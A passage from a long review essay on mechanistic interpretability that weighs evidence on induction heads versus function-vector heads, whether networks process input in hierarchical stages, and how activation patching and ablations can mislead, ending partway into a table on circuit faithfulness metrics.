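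Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one, which suggests that it misses something important. Few-shot ability improves greatly with size, so a measure that is about the same for both models is a poor guide to it. Olsson and colleagues also found that the larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins.

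### Scrubbing the simple story

Redwood Research tested the mechanism in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, where it should work best. The team used causal scrubbing, which takes the activations that should be irrelevant under a given story and replaces them with activations from other text. They found two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first, and tested only predictions after tokens for which copying tends to help.

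When the induction heads received unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The team scored each story by how much of that difference of 0.053 it recovered. This is a stricter scale than one that starts from shuffled answers, because everything else in the model still works at 0%. They scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately, then all at once:

| Story about what the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
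|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token, previous-token head, copied token | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the two tokens before each position | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, with three heads treated as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
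| Also some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple story recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. It was most wrong about the queries. In the story, the induction head searches for the current token alone, but in this model the head also uses the tokens before it. If the text contains X A B and later X A, a match on both X and A is better evidence that B will follow than a match on A alone.

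Other paths adjust for how the first layer changes each token. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current position and so add a predictable transformation of the token to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to have learned to read tokens in this transformed form. Three heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which has almost the same effect as attending to the current token itself, because all the copies carry nearly the same information in the first layer. Treating the two as equivalent raised the queries from 87% to 97%.

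The previous-token head also has exceptions. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and connects "ve" with "I". Adding a few rules about quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops raised the total from 86% to 89%.

In every row, the score for all three claims together is within about two points of the product of their separate scores (for the simple story, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 36%). This suggests that the simple story's total was low because three partly correct claims had to hold at once, not because one of them was completely false. The 91% story scores higher than the 89% one but is not better in every respect, because it leaves four heads intact with no explanation of what they do.

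So even in this small model, the two-head circuit is correct in outline but leaves out much of the detail. There is some evidence that copying in larger models depends on similar connections. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) used the weights alone to measure how well each component's output lines up with what later components read. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuits. Wang then deleted two dimensions of the residual stream identified by these measurements, which destroyed 82 to 96% of the copying ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. This supports the claim that heads pass each other the information needed for copying, but it doesn't show what else those dimensions carry.

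### Removing induction heads from larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) supplied some of the missing ablations and measured few-shot accuracy directly in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The examples never used the same pairing of words as the question, so exact matching was not enough to answer it.

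They removed the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads in Llama, by setting their outputs to an average. As a control they removed random heads from the same layers. They also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier:

| Model and task | Whole model | Top 1% removed | Pattern blocked | Random 1% removed |
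|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama, word pairs, 5 examples | 83.1% | 72.1% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| InternLM2, letters, 10 examples | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2, word pairs, 5 examples | 76.8% | 66.5% | 64.9% | 76.1% |

The first row contains the largest drop, given in the paper's abstract as "up to ~32%", which means percentage points. In InternLM2, the largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 18.2 points. The model's gain from seeing examples usually shrank on ordinary language tasks too. When judging the sentiment of film reviews, Llama did worse with ten examples than with none.

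These are large effects from very few heads, and the random controls rule out general damage. But all the tasks involve classification, with the possible labels shown in the examples. A head that finds a similar example and copies its label can solve them, which makes them unusually favourable to induction heads. Blocking the attention pattern would also disrupt a head that used the labels in some other way. Labels follow colons, and the model answers at a colon, so the block stops these heads from reading earlier labels at that point.

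### Function-vector heads

Research on function vectors in 2023 and 2024 led to a rival account. A function vector is a list of numbers, built from the outputs of certain attention heads, that represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. If researchers add the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's activations, the model can produce opposites without any examples in the prompt.

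To find the heads responsible, researchers first average each head's output over many prompts for a task $t$, giving $\bar a^{\,t}$. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and put the average back in one head at a time. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S(a) = f\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}\big) - f\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

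where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ is the model's probability. This is the denoising form of activation patching, with an average in place of a single clean run. Researchers repeat it over many prompts and tasks, and take the heads with the highest average scores.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

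Removing heads with high induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to find the function-vector heads.

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but most of this effect disappeared when the exclusion rule was applied. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind had about the same effect.

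The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This removes most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who measured token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy. The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova remains, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. However, they did not control for overlap between the two kinds of head, and their tasks favoured copying. Repeating their ablations while sparing the function-vector heads would show whether the overlap or the choice of tasks matters more.

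The comparison is not entirely even, because researchers choose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for the final test prevents outright circularity, but heads selected for helping with few-shot tasks in general should also matter on new ones. Removing up to a fifth of all heads, starting with the strongest induction heads outside the protected group, had very little effect, and this result is more informative than the comparison.

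A null result like this can occur when some heads in a group have opposite effects that cancel out. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied tasks in which a hidden rule assigned labels to pairs of numbers, and found that some candidate function-vector heads supported the right label while others suppressed it. Removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three models and two kinds of rule. In one case, removing the supporters changed the balance between the right and wrong labels by −0.25 nats and removing the suppressors changed it by +0.29 nats, but removing both changed it by almost nothing. Nobody has shown that induction heads split in this way on few-shot tasks, but measuring the heads' separate effects would be a useful check on Yin and Steinhardt's result.

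### Are induction heads a stepping stone?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then fell. They found no case of the reverse. They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that models learn early and that helps them learn the function-vector mechanism later.

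This would make induction heads important even if the finished model no longer needs them for few-shot tasks. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a finished model cannot test this idea, because ablation shows only what the model needs at that stage. Testing the idea requires intervening during training.

Şahin and colleagues did this with billion-parameter models. They trained one in the usual way. For another, they removed the reward for copying by leaving out of the loss the second token of any adjacent pair that had already appeared in the text, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. This model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, the model with random exclusions scored 93.5% on the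 repetition test, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the one trained without the reward for copying.

After training, the two models did nearly equally well on 34 abstractive tasks. The ordinary model scored 20.6%, and the model with little copying scored 19.5%. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers came from copying, because a few tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. When the team chose examples that did not contain the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the model with little copying rose to 22.1%. Both models began to improve at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the model with little copying, and the model still depended on them.

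These results are strong evidence against the idea that a sudden burst of strong induction heads has to come before learning from the prompt. A weaker version of the idea could still be true, because some copying survived and a few weak induction heads might be enough to start that learning. Stricter training, which also excluded tokens merely similar to earlier ones, cut random repetition by 89%. When the answers were kept out of the examples, the resulting model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they clearly differed. However, all the accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind.

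The experiment also helps explain the sudden jump that made induction heads famous. In the model with little copying, the token-loss difference got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only on tokens that could not be copied, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, and there was no clear difference between the models. The jump mostly reflects how often text repeats itself. Induction heads are therefore a good explanation of how models come to predict repeated text, but a poor explanation of how they infer a task from examples and supply an answer that the prompt doesn't contain.

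The division between the two kinds of head also holds in larger models, including some trained in unusual ways, but the balance can shift. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models in the three-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its own layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference.

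But when the team removed a larger share of the heads, losing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in its original four layers. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends partly on how its developers built it, and a result from one kind of transformer may not carry over to another of the same size.

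## Do networks process their input in a hierarchy of stages?

In the induction circuit, one layer has to finish before another can start. A much older story describes whole networks this way, with early layers extracting simple properties and later layers combining them into complex ones. In image networks, edges supposedly combine into parts and parts into objects. In language models, grammar supposedly comes before meaning. Supporting either version requires showing both that the early layers contain the simple properties and that the later steps depend on them.

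### From edges to curves

The best evidence for the image version covers a single step, in Google's image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) remarks that it is easy to imagine how a network could build these neurons from earlier edge detectors, for example by adding up the evidence from edges that lie along the curve. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and used its core ideas to build an artificial network by hand. The handmade neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations.

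This is good evidence for the third of the four claims, about how the network computes something, because a badly mistaken reading of the weights would probably not have produced matching responses. However, researchers had missed some curve detectors by looking only at single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more of them among extracted units.

*Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, points out that people who disagree about whether a neuron detects something may be making different claims. Researchers can fairly easily show that a curve is present whenever a curve-detecting neuron fires strongly. This doesn't show that the network goes on to recognise a dog by its outline, and a well-known experiment suggested that networks like this one mostly don't recognise objects that way.

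### Texture or shape?

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, and showed them to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over an image. People mostly chose the category that matched the shape, while the CNNs mostly chose the category that matched the texture. A network could therefore contain edge and curve detectors without using them to assemble the shapes of objects.

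Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment's design pushed networks towards texture answers and people towards shape answers. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture than shape. The texture also carried colours and bits of outline, so a "texture" answer might have relied on those. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette. A forced choice between two cues shows which one the network follows when they conflict, which may differ from what it needs in an ordinary photograph.

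Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary images from 16 categories. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, or removed the colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. ResNet50 is a widely used CNN, and CLIP is a transformer trained on images with captions:

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
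|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

This answer also depends on the design of the test. With only the nine-piece version, the basic ResNet50 would have appeared to rely slightly more on texture than on shape. The treatments also differed in strength. By the team's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, and these could confuse a network by themselves. However, the same smoothing substantially harmed the performance of networks trained on aerial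 and satellite images, so it can reveal a reliance on texture.

I think the most interesting result for the hierarchy is that the basic network still classified 83.2% of the images correctly after their nine pieces were shuffled. Shuffling scrambles the arrangement of the pieces but leaves parts up to about 75 pixels wide intact. The result fits a network that recognises parts but hardly checks how they fit together, which would mean it skips the hierarchy's last step, assembling parts into objects. But people did even better on the same images, and they can assemble objects, so a high score doesn't show that the network can't. With only 16 categories and photographs that were mostly easy for a ResNet50, a single recognisable part may be enough. Both studies changed only the images, so their results don't show which layers do what.

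### Grammar before meaning?

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, made the best-known case for stages in a language model. They trained probes on BERT for eight tasks and reported a natural order: parts of speech, then phrases and grammatical relations, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. They gave each probe access to one more layer at a time and recorded the gain in its score, $\Delta_\ell$, from adding layer $\ell$. Each task's place in the order came partly from its "expected layer":

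$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}$$

The order held only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and changed the label to an organisation only after identifying Toronto as what was "smoked". Tenney and colleagues warned that their probes don't show whether the network uses the information they detect.

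Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, showed that even the order is doubtful. The expected layer conflates where the gains occur with how widely they are spread. In a 24-layer model, a task with equal gains in every layer has an expected layer of 12.5, while one with equal gains in only the first three layers has an expected layer of 2. The first task looks "later" although it makes as much progress in layer 1 as in layer 24. The tasks with widely spread gains are those about meaning. For all eight tasks, the largest single gain came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came in the first layer.

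Niu and colleagues then built a probe that learns which layers and words to draw on, and ran it with 20 random seeds on ten other tasks. They measured how well the preferred layers matched the expected order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Tau was 0.503 for all ten tasks, but only 0.134 without the two tasks about surface features such as sentence length. So surface information is in lower layers of BERT, but they could not separate grammar from meaning by layer. The 0.134 may be partly due to the labels, since the "meaning" tasks included tense and whether the subject is plural, which they agree are arguably grammar.

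Other studies still find some order. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, recovered it from the words BERT predicts at each layer, but the layers differed between types of word. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Echoes of BERT*, probed 25 models, including recent ones such as Llama 3.1, and report that the hierarchical organisation persists. Like the original result, this is evidence that the information is present in the layers, not that the models use it.

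### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested use by deleting a property from BERT's activations and checking whether it still predicted the right words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. If the rows of $W$ are a probe's directions, each step replaces the activations $h$ with $Ph$, where $P$ is a projection chosen so that

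$$W P h = 0 \quad \text{for every } h$$

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when it could see them in the input. Removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer did not harm its predictions, although a probe could find the boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing. Removing information about parts of speech did a lot of harm, and BERT began to predict words like "rotate" and "final" where it had correctly predicted "and" and "a". Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much its removal mattered. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing than this overall statistic, because with only six properties a rank correlation would need to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant.

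The size of the effects was also misleading. To delete grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, which would ruin almost any model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that for two of three properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then tried methods that remove only one direction per label. The table gives BERT's word accuracy with the original method and with the more precise LEACE, both from their experiments:

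| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Original method | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.8% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 90.0% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.4% | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With LEACE, all three properties still matter, but their effects are much smaller than originally reported. Coarse parts of speech, the easiest property to decode, now have the smallest effect. The results therefore still support the warning against judging a property's importance by probe accuracy, but they undermine most of the earlier evidence about how much BERT depends on grammar.

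Elazar and colleagues also removed properties one layer at a time. With the words visible, deleting coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 percentage points more than the control did. They took this as evidence against the pipeline, which puts parts of speech early, but their own data suggest a simpler explanation. After a deletion in the first seven layers, later layers largely recovered the information, presumably from the words themselves. After a deletion in the upper layers, they recovered much less. Layer 11 may matter most because only one layer follows it to recover the information. When BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy fell most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Neither pattern shows when BERT first computes a part of speech.

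### Deleting and swapping layers

A blunter test disrupts whole layers, regardless of grammar or meaning. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

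A strict assembly line could not work with two of its stations exchanged. To see what a swap measures, let $f$ and $g$ be the functions that two neighbouring layers compute, each adding its result to the residual stream $h$. The normal result minus the swapped one is

$$\big[g(h+f(h)) - g(h)\big] - \big[f(h+g(h)) - f(h)\big]$$

Both brackets are small if neither layer's result depends much on what the other has just added. Deleting a layer, by contrast, removes its whole contribution. The robustness of the middle layers therefore suggests that neighbouring layers work largely in parallel, although it doesn't rule out broad stages that each span many layers.

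The residual stream probably explains much of this. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), image networks with residual connections, which add each layer's result to a running sum, also tolerate layer deletions, while CNNs without these connections do not. A hierarchy of stages may therefore describe older image networks better than it describes transformers.

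Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages, in which the model joins tokens into words and names, builds features of the text, turns these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction by suppressing alternatives. The deletions support a special role for the first layer and, less consistently, the last. The evidence for the boundary in the middle is observational, mainly that logit-lens readings start to approach the final prediction about halfway through.

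Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide causal evidence for that boundary. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. If layer $l$ normally adds $c_l$, and adds $\bar c_l$ after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers, but skipping one in the second half had little. The late layers were still just as important for predicting the current token. But when the team skipped them only at earlier positions, the processing of later tokens hardly changed, except when the skipped layer was one of a few at the very top. So the second half mostly adjusts the current prediction and does not prepare results for later use. Most of these measurements come from only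 ten maths problems, although the team saw the same pattern in other Llama and Qwen models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) used similar interventions and reports a compatible result, that later layers depend more on the middle layers than on the outer ones.

The evidence therefore supports only a coarse order. The first layer prepares the input, the layers up to about the middle build information that other layers and later tokens need, and the rest refine the prediction. These stages in producing the next token don't correspond to grammar and meaning.

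### Do later steps happen in later layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, with each step using the result of the one before, it should use its deeper layers more on longer problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in maths problems of increasing difficulty and in questions that chain together several facts, such as the capital of the country where a certain author was born. They tested 20 examples at each level and found no sign of it.

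In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded entities from the activations for the same collection of chained questions. For questions with four links, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first intermediate answer became readable only at layer 5.6, at the token naming the subject. This reversal did not occur for questions with two links, which provided most of the earlier evidence for step-by-step processing. Early decoding does not prove that the model had finished the problem, since a question that asks for a capital narrows down the answer before the model has identified the country. But together with the layer-skipping results, the reversal makes a strict sequence of steps unlikely.

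The order of processing may also differ between kinds of content. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) used interchange interventions to test whether models collect information in early layers and apply rules to it later. For if-then rules, the conclusion was settled after about five layers. For statements about all members of a group, replacing the predicate changed the answer in 40% of cases at every layer, so there was no layer after which the predicate stopped affecting the answer.

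Transformers can learn to use their layers differently. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths, and those models used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model on similar problems mostly failed to produce the same change, so the even spread of work across layers seems to come from pretraining and to be hard to undo afterwards.

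## When does a successful intervention mislead?

A random control was enough to show that early estimates of BERT's dependence on grammar were too high. But it cannot catch cases where researchers mistakenly infer that the network produces a behaviour the same way without the intervention, because in those cases the intervention changes the output as the story predicts and random changes do not. An intervention can also have so little effect that a component the network relies on looks unimportant.

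### A route the network does not use

Patching a whole component replaces everything it represents. To isolate one piece of information, researchers often patch from input A into input B along a single direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and leave the rest of the activation as it was:

$$h_B' = h_B + v\,v^\top (h_A - h_B)$$

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can succeed through a normally dormant pathway. They call this an interpretability illusion. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give an example with three activations in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Input A produces $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$. The output is the sum of the second and third activations, $h_2 + h_3$, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second could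 affect it but is 0 for both inputs, so only the third causes the outputs to differ.

Now patch from A into B along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_B' = (0,0,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 0)\,(1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output becomes 1, as for A, although the third number has not changed. The patch took the difference from the number that has no effect on the output and wrote it into the dormant one. Patching the numbers one at a time shows this. Patching the first alone gives $(2, 0, 0)$ and patching the second alone gives $(0, 0, 0)$, so the output stays at 0. Patching the third alone changes it to 1.

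MLP layers offer plenty of room for this illusion. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names, ending in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the other name, "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 plays almost no part. The team trained one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream to carry the signal. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for the right name it removed, with scores above 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

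| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the three heads that copy the name. Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The team could find a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

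### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check can reject a correct direction. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third number carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is the right direction. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, patching along the full direction gave an output of 5, but patching along the shortened one gave only 1.8.

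This objection depends on leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ unscaled. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. The correct direction then passes the check, but so does the illusory $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because both directions have the same remainder in a network with a single output. The toy network is therefore too small to test the check. GPT-2's MLP, with 768 outputs, does not have this problem.

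Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They warn that the team's score would count a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% as an effect of about 50%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 normally gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1, so removing nearly half of that advantage, measured in log-odds, is a large shift. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. The team trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more general than produce one particular answer.

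The deeper disagreement is about how to describe the result. Wu and colleagues compare the toy network to computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways, and think the patch reveals something about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could be described as containing two signals that cancel, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Under either description, the layer as a whole does not supply the signal, so the patch cannot show that the model normally relies on the layer for it.

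Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, had a larger effect than the entire residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). When effects are roughly linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. On a film-review task, they trained directions in the last state before the output, using a common objective that always rewards a larger effect. In six small models, patching along these directions moved the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the whole input did. In fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of the whole input removed most of the excess. A useful check is therefore to patch the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has a larger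 effect, the excess should not count as stronger evidence.

### Activations the network never produces

In the three-number example, the patch gave the second number a value it never takes by itself. An intervention can also create a combination of values that never occurs normally, even if each value is within its normal range. Suppose a network's activations are always $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and a later unit fires only when their sum exceeds 1.5. Copying one number from one run into the other can produce $(1, 1)$, which makes the unit fire even though it never does in a normal run.

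*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that measuring how far the activations have moved cannot separate the two cases, because both increase the distance. An unnatural state does not automatically invalidate a test, however. For example, Othello-GPT usually predicted the right moves for edited boards that no legal game could reach.

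Researchers can reduce the risk by using replacement values from real inputs, varying the edit's strength, and comparing the edit with random ones of the same size. Grant and colleagues also adapted a training loss that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. For more direct evidence about the mechanism, researchers can trace the effect through components that are active without the patch. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual-stream direction. The heads that send the name signal write to that direction, which closely matches the one the name-copying heads are most sensitive to.

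Edits to extracted features need a further precaution. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of model that researchers often use to extract features, rebuilds an activation $h$ only approximately from its feature values $z$. Replacing $h$ with the rebuilt version can therefore change the output before anyone edits a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change,

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

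where $D$ turns feature values into activations and $z'$ contains the edited values. If $z' = z$, the network runs exactly as before. This removes the reconstruction error from the test, but the edited activation may still be one that no input would produce.

### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating a layer measures the damage that remains after later layers have responded to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared this total effect with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the predicted token, using 1,209 factual prompts and Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

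In one example, the team ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often push down the leading token, also pushed it down less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it offset about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 3 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.9. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout causes this compensation, but the developers trained this model without dropout.

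Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these components do not switch on in response to damage but were already pushing against the removed signal. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the preference for the right answer. The team set those neurons to a series of doses $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the right answer:

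$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 directions and negative for 52 of them, so those 52 gave more support as the signal weakened. A component that stayed at its resting level until the signal had gone would not produce a straight line. The evidence comes from one task and from directions chosen because their output favours or suppresses words about truth and falsity, so other kinds of compensation may work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both a growing backup response and fading suppression as researchers removed ten attention heads from another model, Pythia-410M. The steady coupling that Ahmad and colleagues describe could produce either.

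Their dose scale also shows why a single ablation is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false version. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement moves it past the false value, which is a dose of −2. On the false statement, the same ablation moves the activation further from the true value, which is a dose of 2. This strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

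Besides varying the dose, researchers can ablate the main components first and then measure the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for the names task in GPT-2 small, where researchers already knew of eight backup heads for the three heads that copy the name. In an ordinary ablation ranking, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. When the three main heads were removed first, this rose to 94%. The same procedure could test whether induction heads act as backups for function-vector heads, since removing induction heads alone had little effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models.

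### One circuit, many scores

The circuit proposed for the names task kept 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name in its original test, which replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%:

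| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
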